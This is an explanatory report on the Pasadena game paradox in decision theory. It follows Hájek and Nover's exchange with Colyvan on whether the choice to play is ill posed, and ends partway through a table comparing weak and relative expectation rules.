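# Hájek and Nover's "Perplexing Expectations": The Reply to Colyvan on the Pasadena Game

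## The Pasadena game and why it has no expected value

The Pasadena game is an imaginary gamble on the tosses of a fair coin, with alternating prizes and penalties that grow without limit. The usual way to value a gamble is to multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results, but this gives no definite answer for the Pasadena game. The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the game in *Vexing expectations* (2004), a paper in the journal *Mind*, as a problem for decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses when outcomes are uncertain. Mark Colyvan replied in the same journal in 2006 that the choice whether to play is ill posed, meaning that it has no correct answer. Hájek and Nover answered him in the same issue with "Perplexing Expectations".

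### Expected utility and the St Petersburg game

The expected utility of a bet is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. (Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing, and it need not track money.) Suppose a bet offers one chance in two of winning 6 units of utility, one chance in four of winning 4, and one chance in four of losing 8. Its expected utility is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, so by that rule the bet is better than any option with an expected utility below 2. When a bet has finitely many outcomes, the order in which the terms are added doesn't affect the total.

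The St Petersburg game has infinitely many. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if heads first comes up on toss n, the player wins 2^n units of utility: 2 for heads at once, 4 for heads on the second toss, 8 on the third. The probability that heads first comes up on toss n is 1/2^n, so each possible outcome contributes exactly 1 to the expected utility:

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

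The sum is infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who follows the rule should give up any finite amount for a single play, even though three plays in four bring in 4 units or less.

Nicolaus Bernoulli posed an early version of the St. Petersburg puzzle in 1713, with payoffs in coins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Gabriel Cramer answered in 1728 that extra money matters less and less to someone who already has a great deal, which makes the game's value finite. His answer resolves only the version in coins, since one can always raise the prizes enough to offset this effect. Philosophers now skip this adjustment by stating the payoffs in utility from the start, as Nover and Hájek do.

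An infinite expected utility is hard to believe, but it settles whether to buy a game because it exceeds any finite price. The Pasadena game has no expected utility to compare with its price.

### The payoffs and their sum

The tosses are the same as before. If heads first comes up on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n units when n is odd and loses 2^n/n units when n is even.

| Heads first on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
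|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

The 2^n in each payoff cancels the 2^n in its probability and leaves 1/n, with a plus sign for odd n and a minus sign for even n. The expected utility should therefore be the sum

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − ...

Adding from left to right gives running totals of 1, 0.5, 0.83, 0.58 and 0.78, which converge to ln 2, about 0.69, from alternating sides. This limit follows from the standard formula ln(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − ..., with x set to 1. The game has no expected value, even though these totals converge.

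But take the same numbers in another order, with two losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + ...

Every term of the first series appears here exactly once. Combining each gain with the loss right after it turns 1 − 1/2 into 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 into 1/6, and 1/5 − 1/10 into 1/10. The result is 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + ..., which is the original series with every term halved, so the total is half of ln 2, about 0.35. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011), in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, give an example in which taking two gains before each loss raises the total to 1.5 times ln 2, about 1.04. In general, repeatedly taking *a* gains and then *b* losses gives a total of ln 2 + ½ ln(*a*/*b*). With one gain to every four losses, the total is exactly zero and the game looks fair.

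A series of this kind is conditionally convergent, which means that it converges only because its positive and negative terms partly cancel. In his rearrangement theorem, Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that reordering the terms of any such series can make it converge to any total, or fail to converge at all.

The losses add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + ..., which is half of the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... The harmonic series grows without bound, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, the next four terms add up to more than 1/2, so do the next eight, and so on. The total of the losses is therefore infinite. The total of the gains is infinite too, because each gain is larger than the loss that follows it. In every conditionally convergent series, the positive terms and the negative terms both have infinite totals. If both totals were finite, the sum would be the gains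 minus the losses, whatever the order. If only the gains were infinite, the sum would be infinite in any order, as it is for the St Petersburg game.

Because the supplies of gains and losses are both infinite, the terms can be ordered to sum to any target. The University of Warwick's *MA131* lecture notes on analysis outline the proof. To reach 10, for example, we add gains until the running total passes 10 (which takes about 68 million of them), then add losses until it drops below 10, then return to gains, and so on. Each time the total crosses 10, it overshoots by no more than the size of the last term added, and these overshoots shrink towards zero because the terms do. A variant of this procedure sends the total to plus or minus infinity.

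A sum that converges in one particular order is therefore not enough to give a gamble an expected value. In *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, Sprenger and Heesen (2011) use a definition that also requires the products of probability and payoff to have a finite total when their minus signs are ignored. In a footnote they allow for the case where only the gains or only the losses are infinite, which covers the St Petersburg game. The Pasadena game meets neither condition, because its gains and losses each contribute an infinite amount. Its expectation is therefore undefined, not infinite or zero.

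### The dropped cards and the Altadena game

Mathematicians would not object so far, since some sums have no value and this is one of them. Nover and Hájek want to show that a person deciding whether to play still has a real problem, and they use a story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The people offering the game have written its payoffs on a stack of cards, one for each possible outcome. The top card lists a $2 payoff if the first heads is on toss 1, the next lists the penalty for toss 2, and so on. Then they drop the cards and pick them up in a different order. The player is rightly not bothered, because each card still states the same payoff and the cards together specify the game completely.

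Yet a player who calculates the expected utility from the new stack, taking the cards in order, may get 0.35 instead of the old stack's 0.69, or may get minus infinity. The story relies on the premise that a gamble's worth depends only on what the gamble is. Shuffling the cards changes the list but not the gamble, so a figure that varies with the shuffle can't be the gamble's worth. Nover and Hájek conclude that one can make the game seem as desirable or undesirable as one likes by reordering its payoff table, and that decision theory gives no guidance exactly when a chooser needs it. They consider excluding such games by restricting decision theory to finitely many possible states or to utilities with upper and lower limits, but reject both restrictions.

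The Altadena game, also Nover and Hájek's, makes it harder to dismiss the problem by saying that some gambles have no price. It is the Pasadena game with every payoff raised by one unit, so the first five payoffs are 3, −1, 11/3, −3 and 37/5. Whatever the coin does, a ticket for Altadena leaves its holder one unit better off than a ticket for Pasadena would. Altadena is therefore better by dominance, the rule that an option is better if it turns out better in every possible state, and hardly anyone would hesitate to choose it.

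Expected utility does not deliver this ranking. The extra unit would add 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 to Pasadena's expectation, but that expectation is undefined. Altadena's is undefined too, because its gains and losses are still both infinite, so neither expectation is larger than the other. The axioms behind the theory, the basic conditions on rational preference from which expected utility follows, do not deliver the ranking either. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2008) reports a proof by Terrence Fine that the standard axioms are consistent with any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games. Someone could value Pasadena at 5 and Altadena at 2 without violating any of the axioms.

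Adding dominance as a separate rule would settle how this pair compares. It would not settle the original choice, because playing the Pasadena game is better than not playing if the first heads comes up on an odd toss and worse if it comes up on an even one.

The economist Robert Vivian argues from theory and simulation, in *Considering the Pasadena "Paradox"* (2006), that the game leads to no paradox and no inconsistency in decision theory. His test, which he sets out in *Considering the Harmonic Sequence "Paradox"* (2009), is whether the average found by simulating a game differs significantly and inexplicably from the calculated expected value. This test is reasonable for the St Petersburg puzzle, but it does not address Nover and Hájek's complaint that the Pasadena game has no calculated expected value to compare with a simulated average.

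### Adding in the order of the tosses

Most people who meet the game object that although the cards may get shuffled, the tosses have a fixed order, so we should add the terms in that order. Doing so gives Pasadena a value of ln 2 and Altadena a value of 1 + ln 2, which ranks the two games correctly. Long runs of repeated play also tend to produce averages near those values.

Nover and Hájek deny that any order of adding the terms is privileged, and Sprenger and Heesen find their case convincing. Sprenger and Heesen's own table describes the gamble completely without listing the outcomes in toss order. It puts heads on the first toss in the middle, with the gains extending to the right and the losses to the left, so there is no first entry from which to start adding.

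One play of the Pasadena game ends in a single payoff, so the toss order is an order of alternatives. A player never collects 2, then pays 2, then collects 8/3. Lauwers and Vallentyne defend adding in a natural order in some cases, such as when value is spread over the days of a life. They argue that one should not add up Monday and Wednesday while leaving out Tuesday, because nobody can live through Monday and Wednesday without living through Tuesday. That reason does not apply to the payoffs of a single gamble, and for risky options Lauwers and Vallentyne look for structure in the probabilities and payoffs themselves. Where value is spread over things with no natural order, such as people, they accept that a conditionally convergent sum leaves the total completely indeterminate. This last case involves no chance, and Peterson (2013), in *A Generalization of the Pasadena Puzzle*, builds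 on the same fact, that the total value an act produces can depend on the order of addition even when the chooser can predict everything that will happen.

The Pasadena game can be played without tossing a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to run the St Petersburg game with a single throw of a dart at a line, where the first half of the line stands for heads on toss 1, the next quarter for heads on toss 2, and so on. The Pasadena game can run on the same line. The segments can also be laid down in a different sequence, say tosses 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, which is the order that gave half of ln 2. If the rule is to add the terms in the order in which the apparatus arranges them, the coin game is worth 0.69 and the dart game 0.35, although every payoff has the same probability in both. Someone who followed the rule would pay a third of a unit to swap a dart ticket for a coin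 ticket and get nothing for it. A defender of the toss order could reply that these are two different gambles, but it is hard to see why the difference should matter to a player who cares only about the payoffs.

In *Putting Expectations In Order*, Alan Baker (2007) argues that standard decision theory is sensitive to the order of the terms and ought to be. He also disputes Nover and Hájek's claim that decision theory gives no verdict on the Pasadena game, arguing that it gives several conflicting ones. Which description is right depends on what one means by expected utility. The strict definition requires the terms to have a finite sum when their minus signs are ignored. The game fails this requirement, so it has no expected utility and there are no verdicts to conflict. If one instead accepts the sum of the terms in whatever order they are listed, then 0.69, 0.35 and zero are all verdicts,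 and at most one of them can be correct. Baker's view leaves open which order is right, but it removes the assumption that there cannot be a right one.

Baker then describes a game for which an agreed order would not be enough. In his Alternating St Petersburg game the payoffs keep their full St Petersburg size and alternate in sign: win 2, lose 4, win 8, lose 16. Each outcome contributes 1 or −1, and the sum is

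1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ...

When the terms are added in toss order, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The Pasadena total could settle because its terms shrink towards zero, but the terms here do not shrink, so no order of addition gives a finite sum. Baker regards this game as the genuinely paradoxical one, and he seems to be right that it is the harder case for anyone who hopes to rely on the toss order. The Altadena difficulty also arises here. Raising every payoff by one unit makes the game better in every state, but the running total in toss order eventually swings between values close to 2 and close to 1, so the new game still has no expected utility by which to rank it above the old one.

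## Is the choice whether to play ill posed? Colyvan's argument and the 2006 reply

Looking for the right order in which to add the terms makes sense only if there is a right answer about whether to play. In *No Expectations* (2006), Colyvan denies that there is one. Hájek and Nover report in *Perplexing Expectations* (2006) that he calls the problem ill posed and recommends pluralism about decision rules, the view that decision theory should accept dominance reasoning as well as the rule of maximising expected utility.

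Mathematicians call a problem well posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes only a little when the data change a little. Joseph Bertrand published a familiar example of an ill-posed problem in 1889. He asked how likely a chord drawn at random across a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random. Bertrand's question doesn't specify a method, so it has no single correct answer.

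### Colyvan's argument in steps

For the Pasadena game, the argument needs something like the following steps, reconstructed in this report's wording from Hájek and Nover's summary of Colyvan's position.

1. A decision problem is well posed only if the options, with their payoffs and probabilities, settle which choice is right.
2. When no option dominates another, only a comparison of expected utilities can settle this.
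3. Neither playing the Pasadena game nor declining it dominates the other.
4. The Pasadena game has no expected utility to compare with the zero of declining.
5. So nothing settles whether to play, and the problem is ill posed.

Pluralism then handles the choice between Pasadena and Altadena:

6. Dominance is a rule of rational choice in its own right, and it applies whether or not the options have expected utilities.
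7. Altadena pays one unit more than Pasadena in every state.
8. So anyone choosing between the two should choose Altadena.

The two conclusions are compatible. Someone can use a balance to find out which of two sealed boxes is heavier without learning what either weighs. On this view, "ill posed" describes a particular choice, such as whether to play, and the same game can appear in another choice that is well posed.

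The weak point is the second premise. Colyvan accepts dominance as an extra rule partly because expected utility can't rank Altadena above Pasadena. Having added one rule to fill a gap, he needs a reason to think that no other rule could fill the gap that remains. Hájek and Nover end their reply by raising the possibility of far more rules, and if any of them applies to the choice whether to play, the argument that this choice is ill posed fails.

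### Is the problem well posed?

Hájek and Nover give several reasons to think the problem is well posed. One can reconstruct the main ones from their 2004–2008 writings on the game.

The description of the game leaves nothing out. In the story of the dropped cards, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Hájek and Nover call the game "correctly and completely specified" by what is on the cards. Sprenger and Heesen also call it well defined. The comparison with Bertrand fails because choosing a way to draw the chords changes how often long chords turn up, whereas choosing an order in which to add the Pasadena terms doesn't change how often the player wins, or how much. So the offer is not too vague to assess. But a complete description is not enough to refute Colyvan, because a clear question can still have no answer, as with "What is the largest whole number?"

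The Pasadena game can also be ranked against some other games. Altadena is better than Pasadena, and so is the St Petersburg game, which pays the same if heads comes up at once and more in every other case. The second comparison uses a slightly broader form of dominance, by which an option is better if it is never worse and sometimes better. A gamble about which nothing was true could not be ranked this way. Colyvan can accept this, though, since his pluralism is meant to deliver such rankings. The rankings don't help with the original choice, because no sure amount of utility dominates the Pasadena game or is dominated by it.

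A person who receives the offer has to do something, and declining is also a choice. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) considers a choice between the Pasadena game and a sure 100 units. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching some level. Neither option here dominates the other, and their expected utilities can't be compared. The paper concludes that both choices are permissible, whether one goes by expected utility or by a rule that forbids only stochastically dominated options. On this reading the problem is well posed, because "either is permissible" is an answer.

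This answer is very permissive. About one play in 25 million wins more than a million units, and about one in 50 million loses more than a million. A sure million therefore doesn't stochastically dominate the game, and the game doesn't stochastically dominate a sure loss of a million. If stochastic dominance is the only constraint, a person may give up a million units to play and may equally give up a million to avoid playing. Equal value among the options can't explain this, since a sure million is plainly better than a sure loss of a million. Colyvan could reply that a problem with this sort of answer is what he means by an ill-posed problem, and the disagreement would then be partly about words.

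The two sides differ mainly over whether the fault lies in the decision problem or in decision theory. Hájek and Nover grant that current decision theory leaves it indeterminate how one should value the Pasadena game, but they attribute this to the theory's preference axioms and suggest that further axioms might make the value determinate. If the problem is ill posed, there is no value for further axioms to determine. The current theory's failure to determine a value is compatible with both views, so Colyvan needs an argument that no reasonable addition to the axioms would help, and Hájek and Nover need to produce an addition that does.

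### Why Pasadena is harder than St Petersburg

Hájek and Nover also discuss several ways in which the Pasadena game is more troublesome for decision theory than the St Petersburg game. They illustrate one with truncated games, which the organisers call off, paying nothing, if heads has not appeared by a given toss. A truncated game has finitely many outcomes, so its expected utility is always well defined.

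| Last toss allowed | Value of truncated St Petersburg | Payoff added to Pasadena | Value of truncated Pasadena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 8/3 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 5 | 32/5 | 0.78 |

The full St Petersburg game pays the same as the version truncated at toss 5 if heads comes up by then, and pays a prize instead of nothing if it doesn't. By dominance, it is therefore worth more than the truncated game's 5 units. The same comparison at toss 1,000 shows that it is worth more than 1,000, and the comparison can be repeated at any later toss. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Hájek and Nover conclude that this gives "a principled reason for accepting that it is worth paying any finite amount". The argument uses only dominance and the values of finite games, without summing an infinite series.

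The same argument fails for Pasadena. Allowing a second toss replaces a payoff of nothing with a loss of 2, so the game truncated at toss 2 is worse than the one truncated at toss 1. Allowing a third toss replaces a payoff of nothing with a gain, so the game improves. The full game adds infinitely many gains and losses to any truncated version, which makes it better in some states and worse in others. Neither game dominates the other, so the expectations of the truncated games, such as 0.5 and 0.83, do not bound the value of the full game.

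Dominance applies if we remove only the losses from the Pasadena game, or only the gains, but the resulting bounds are useless. The game without losses is better than Pasadena and has infinite expected utility, while the game without gains is worse and has an expected utility of minus infinity. Restoring the first thousand losses to the former, or the first thousand gains to the latter, does not change these results.

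The truncated values settle towards ln 2, unlike the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on, but this limit depends on calling the game off in toss order. Suppose the organisers instead add paying tosses in the order that gave half of ln 2: first 1, 2 and 4, then 3, 6 and 8, then 5, 10 and 12. These games are also finite and eventually include every payoff, but their values are 0.25, 0.29 and 0.31, approaching half of ln 2.

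Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that truncation solves the problems of Pasadena and its relatives better than rival proposals do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the underlying principle is that every lottery has some probability threshold below which a rational person may ignore an outcome. The value of the Pasadena game depends heavily on that threshold. Someone who ignores everything after toss 10 values the game at about 0.65, and someone who ignores everything after toss 11 values it at about 0.74. At a price of 0.7, the first should decline and the second should play. The principle guarantees only that a threshold exists, so it doesn't settle which of them is right.

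The St Petersburg game is not well behaved either. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) use the truncation argument to argue that a ticket is worth more than any finite amount of money, then add an upper bound. Suppose someone owns something worth more than every finite amount, such as a priceless artwork. The game always pays a finite amount, so by dominance it is better to keep the artwork than to swap it for a ticket. A ticket is therefore worth less than anything that is worth more than every finite amount. Nothing lies between these two bounds, so Russell and Isaacs conclude that the game has no fair value.

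They also describe how a person who reasons this way can lose money and gain nothing. She holds one St Petersburg ticket and spends $50 on travel to exchange it for $100 plus a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game. When she arrives, she learns that the second ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, whose result is still unknown, is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. The same would have happened with any other result, because every result is finite.

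So the truncation argument may lead to preferences that a sensible person should not have, but it still implies that one should buy at any finite price. For Pasadena, the same reasoning gives no answer at any price, which makes it the harder case for a theory meant to guide choice.

### Fine's proof and the reply to it

In 2006, a critic could object to the claim that current axioms leave the Pasadena game's value indeterminate, because nobody had checked how much those axioms leave open. Fine's *Evaluating the Pasadena, Altadena, and St Petersburg Gambles* (2008) answered this objection by proving that the axioms allow any finite values for the three games, even if the ordinary preferences among games with finite expected values don't change.

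A short calculation illustrates how the axioms allow so many values for the Pasadena game. Among other things, they require the value of a mixture of two gambles to be the average of their values, weighted by probability. Suppose someone values Pasadena at 5. Half the time the game pays 2 at once, and otherwise the player goes on to the rest of the game. For the average to be 5, the rest must be worth 8. The rest is itself an even chance of losing 2 or going on, so what follows must be worth 18, and what follows that must be worth 33⅓. These figures never contradict one another, though they look absurd. Each step moves the excess value to a later part of the game, which has no expected value to check it against. The axioms deal with finitely many pieces at a time, and no finite number of steps reaches the end of the game, so a starting value of −5 or 5,000 works just as well.

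The axioms therefore allow a person to value Pasadena above both St Petersburg and Altadena, even though both games dominate it. Someone who values Pasadena at 5 and Altadena at 2 should be willing to trade an Altadena ticket plus 2 units for a Pasadena ticket on the same tosses, which leaves her 3 units worse off however the coin falls. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover argue that Fine's result should serve as a reductio of the standard theory (a refutation by absurd consequence) rather than a resolution of the paradox, and they call for new axioms.

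Whether Fine's result is a reductio of the standard theory depends on whether the theory treats its axioms as sufficient for rational preference or only as necessary. The axioms permit a preference for Pasadena over Altadena but do not imply that Pasadena is better, which shows that they are incomplete, not that they are false. If the theory also claims that satisfying the axioms is enough to make a person's preferences rational, Fine's result refutes that claim, given that it is irrational to prefer a game that is worse in every state. A defender who regards the axioms only as necessary conditions can accept the proof. Hájek and Nover's request for additional axioms also fits the view that the existing ones are incomplete. Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and Weak Expectations*, describes the result as one about "a certain standard set of axioms" and suggests that long-run payoffs might constrain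 the value further.

Fine's proof supports half of Colyvan's position. It shows that a preference for Altadena does not follow from the standard axioms, so anyone who wants that preference has to add dominance, as Colyvan's pluralism does. The proof doesn't support the charge that the choice whether to play is ill posed, because a further principle might single out one of the many values consistent with the axioms. Fine describes the games as well defined.

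### Which axioms, and how many rules?

Adding dominance as an axiom would rule out valuing Pasadena at 5 and Altadena at 2, but it would permit −1,000 and 1,000. One could also require that raising every payoff by one unit raises the value by one unit. This would fix the difference in value between the two games but still allow values of 5 and 6, or −1,000 and −999, so neither requirement settles whether to play or decline.

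Russell and Isaacs offer a more ambitious candidate, the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which applies to questions with infinitely many possible answers, such as which toss first comes up heads. Under it, a person should prefer one option to another before she knows the answer if she would find it at least as good given every answer and strictly better given at least one. The principle includes a version of dominance, so it ranks Altadena above Pasadena. It also forbids the preferences behind the St Petersburg paradox. The person with two tickets would prefer the first after learning any result of the second, and the second after learning any result of the first, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other. Hájek and Nover could not adopt this principle and keep their conclusion that the St Petersburg game is worth any finite price.

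Hájek and Nover's other aim for future research, unifying the rules, has better prospects for this pair of games. A pluralist needs to know which rule to follow when the rules disagree, and a single principle that yields both expected utility and dominance would remove that need. Lauwers and Vallentyne propose a principle of roughly this kind for sums that depend on order. One option is better than another if its total is at least as great under every admissible way of adding, and greater under at least one. Suppose we adapt this to the coin game and admit every order of the tosses, using the same order for both games. Altadena's total then exceeds Pasadena's by 1 whenever the totals are finite, and is never smaller, so Altadena is better without a separate rule of dominance. Pasadena's own total can be anything from minus infinity to infinity, and Lauwers and Vallentyne call such a value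 radically indeterminate. So on the adapted principle, as on Colyvan's view, nothing yet settles whether to play.

Colyvan and Hájek later assessed two such extensions together in *Making Ado Without Expectations* (2016), Colyvan's relative expectation theory and a rival by Paul Bartha. They find that both go some way towards solving the problems but that neither solves them all. *Why Decision Theory Remains Constructively Incomplete* (Lauwers 2016) proves a limit on rankings of gambles that are transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C) and satisfy a weak independence condition. Every such ranking either leaves some gambles unranked or has no explicit description. New axioms could still fix a value for the Pasadena game, but any ranking of this kind that people could write down and follow would leave other choices open.

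## Weak and relative expectations: two rules for games without an expected value

Two new rules for games of this kind appeared in 2008, two years after Colyvan's exchange with Hájek and Nover. Kenny Easwaran, in *Strong and weak expectations*, proposed valuing the Pasadena game by its average payoff over a long series of plays. Colyvan's relative expectation theory compares two games state by state, without putting a value on either one alone. Both rules rank Altadena above Pasadena, but only Easwaran's determines whether to play.

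### The average of many plays

Suppose someone plays a game n times, with fresh tosses each time, and call the total of the payoffs S_n. A number μ is the game's weak expectation if, for every margin δ greater than zero,

P(|S_n/n − μ| ≥ δ) → 0 as n → ∞.

A game has weak expectation μ if the average payoff converges to μ in probability. This means that for any margin and any risk, however small, the chance that the average misses μ by at least that margin is smaller than that risk once the number of plays fixed in advance is large enough. The strong expectation is stricter, because it requires that the running average in a single endless series of plays converge to μ with probability one. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, point out that a finite strong expectation exists exactly when the ordinary expected value is finite. In that case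 the weak expectation equals the expected value, so Easwaran's rule adds verdicts to the standard theory without changing any of its finite ones.

They also give a two-part test for whether a game has a finite weak expectation. First, x multiplied by the probability of winning or losing more than x must shrink to zero as x grows. Second, if every win or loss larger than x is replaced with zero, the game's expected value must approach a limit as x grows. In Pasadena, the chance of a win or loss larger than 2^n/n is 1/2^n (from the second toss on), so the product is 1/n, which shrinks to zero. As the cutoff rises, the expected value goes from 1 − 1/2 to 1 − 1/2 + 1/3, and so on towards ln 2, which is Pasadena's weak expectation. Altadena's is 1 + ln 2, because every play pays one unit more.

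The second part of the test amounts to adding the terms in order of payoff size. Shuffling the cards or rearranging the segments of the dart line doesn't change the payoff sizes, so the weak expectation stays at ln 2 and the problem with the toss order doesn't arise. Nover and Hájek held that no order is privileged, but weak expectation at least gives a reason to favour this one, which is that the averages of actual plays tend towards its total.

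The weak-expectation rule also differs from summing the terms in toss order. The Arroyo game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Bartha's *Making Do Without Expectations* (2016), pays 2, −3, 4, −5 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, the same series as in the Pasadena game. But the chance of a payoff larger than x in absolute value is roughly 1/x, so the product in the first part of the test stays near 1, and the game has no weak expectation.

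### Why the number of plays must be fixed in advance

Easwaran also proved that, with probability one, Pasadena's running average never settles and eventually takes arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. A payoff larger than 10n on play n moves the average by about 10 or more. Such payoffs become less likely as n grows, but their probabilities over all the plays still add up to infinity, so they keep occurring. The same is true with any larger number in place of 10.

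The game can have a weak expectation despite these jumps because they become so widely spaced that a recent one is unlikely at any particular late stage. That chance falls slowly, though. In a million plays, there is about a 6% chance that at least one play wins or loses more than a million units, which is enough to shift the final average by more than one unit. In a billion plays, the chance of a win or loss of more than a billion units is still about 3%.

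A player who can stop after any play can therefore almost certainly make any profit she wants, whatever the fixed price per play. If the seller decides when to stop, he can do the same at her expense. Weak expectation describes only the position of someone who commits to a number of plays beforehand.

### From a long series to a single play

The argument for extending this to a single play is roughly as follows. Someone who commits to enough plays at a price slightly above ln 2 will almost certainly end up behind, and at a price slightly below it she will almost certainly end up ahead. Every play is the same gamble at the same price, so if one play were worth 2, buying at 1.5 would be a good bargain each time and yet almost certainly a bad one over enough plays. In a passage that Sprenger and Heesen quote, Easwaran tentatively concludes that ln 2 should guide the player's decision about a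 single play too. Sprenger and Heesen remark that neither he nor Hájek and Nover, who discussed the proposal in 2008, gave a final verdict on it.

The difficulty is that someone who plays once never receives an average. For an ordinary gamble, a defender of expected utility doesn't need to appeal to long runs, because the axioms of the theory apply directly to a single choice. But Fine proved that the standard axioms leave the value of the Pasadena game open, so the case for giving it a particular value rests on the long run alone.

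Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth, and that nobody should rely on it without further information. A different game also illustrates the worry. Suppose a player has one chance in a million of playing Pasadena with every payoff multiplied by a million, and otherwise gets nothing. The weak expectation is still ln 2, but almost everyone who pays 0.6 for a single play loses 0.6.

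Expected utility theory also values a one-in-a-million chance of winning 690,000 units at 0.69, so long odds alone can't be the objection. But in that case the axioms give a reason to pay for a single try. For the diluted Pasadena game, the only reason given is what would happen over many millions of plays, and a person playing once won't get that many.

Sprenger and Heesen object to an earlier step in the argument. The weak expectation implies that a player's average will be close to ln 2 except in cases whose total probability is less than some small number ε. They argue that she can use this to set a price only if she is willing to ignore those cases. But if she may ignore anything with a probability below ε, she can choose what to ignore. For a given number of plays, there is a level so low that the average falls below it with a probability of less than ε. If she replaces all the results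 below that level with zero, the repeated game has a limit on its losses and none on its gains, so its expected value is infinite. If she removes the highest results instead, its expected value is minus infinity. The same method works for any number of plays, so adding more doesn't help.

One could reply that these truncations are lopsided and a fair procedure would discount very high and very low results evenly. Sprenger and Heesen answer that this begs the question because it assumes a privileged way of neglecting outcomes, just as relying on the toss order assumes a privileged way of adding them.

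Easwaran's defender has a better argument than the appeal to evenness. At a price of 1, the player almost certainly loses overall, so setting aside a small enough set of improbable results leaves only overall losses. Setting aside different improbable results couldn't leave only gains, because she can't be almost certain both to lose and to win. At the same price, she would still almost certainly end up behind in Sprenger and Heesen's lopsided game. Its expected value is infinite only because the calculation drops the rare enormous losses but keeps the rare enormous gains.

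So ln 2 has a status that the other numbers lack, but the objection is still fairly strong. The game has no expected value because of its rare payoffs, and near-certainty about the other payoffs is not by itself a reason to disregard the rare ones. Sprenger and Heesen themselves accept the weak expectation as the price of a repeated, averaged game if utility is bounded.

### Relative expectation

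Colyvan's rule does without long runs. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the probabilities of the possible states, and let a₁ and b₁ be the utilities of options A and B in the first state, a₂ and b₂ in the second, and so on. The relative expectation of A over B is

p₁(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − b₂) + p₃(a₃ − b₃) + ...

A person should choose A over B if and only if this sum is greater than zero. As with an ordinary expected value, the sum must not depend on the order of its terms.

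Colyvan's Petrograd game pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game in every state. Its payoffs are 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on. Both games have infinite expected utility, so the standard rule doesn't favour either. The relative expectation in favour of Petrograd is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Comparing Altadena with Pasadena gives the same sum, without using either game's undefined expectation.

The rule also unifies the two that Colyvan kept separate in 2006, expected utility maximisation and dominance. When both options have finite expected utilities, their relative expectation is the difference between those utilities. When A dominates B, no term is negative and at least one is positive, so the relative expectation favours A. The rule can also rank options when neither dominates. In the Petrogradskij game, the player gets one unit more than in St Petersburg unless heads first comes up on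 toss 100, in which case she gets one unit less. Neither game dominates, but the relative expectation is 1 − 2/2^100, just under 1, in favour of Petrogradskij.

The rule does not settle the original choice of whether to play the Pasadena game. Not playing pays zero in every state, so the differences are just the Pasadena payoffs, and the rule gives back the original series, whose total still depends on the order of its terms. Someone who could choose Pasadena, Altadena or neither would learn from the rule only that she should not choose Pasadena. This is consistent with Colyvan's view in 2006 that the choice whether to play has no correct answer. But Hájek and Nover think there may be one, and his later theory does not help them find it.

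In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham identifies another limit of relative expectations, using a choice between Altadena on one coin and Pasadena on another. Each state must now specify the results of both coins, and a large Pasadena gain may coincide with a small Altadena payoff, or the reverse. The positive and negative differences each contribute an infinite amount, so the relative expectation is undefined. Meacham finds this implausible, since it is hard to see why a second coin should matter to someone who prefers Altadena when both games use the same coin.

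Martin Peterson's Leningrad case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, compares two games that use the same coin for the main game. Leningrad pays the St Petersburg prizes, plus a free St Petersburg game if heads first comes up on toss 3. Leningradskij gives the free game for toss 2 instead. The expected difference between the two is undefined, even though Leningradskij looks better because its bonus is twice as likely. Leningradskij has an infinite expected advantage on toss 2 and an infinite expected disadvantage on toss 3, and infinity minus infinity has no value. Writing the bonus as a list of finite prizes doesn't help, because the sum then contains infinitely many terms of 1/4 and infinitely many of −1/8.

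### Combining the two rules

Neither rule covers everything that the other does.

| Choice | By weak expectation | By relative expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Altadena or Pasadena, same coin | Altadena by 1 | Altadena by 1 |
| Altadena or Pasadena, different coins | Altadena by 1 | no verdict |
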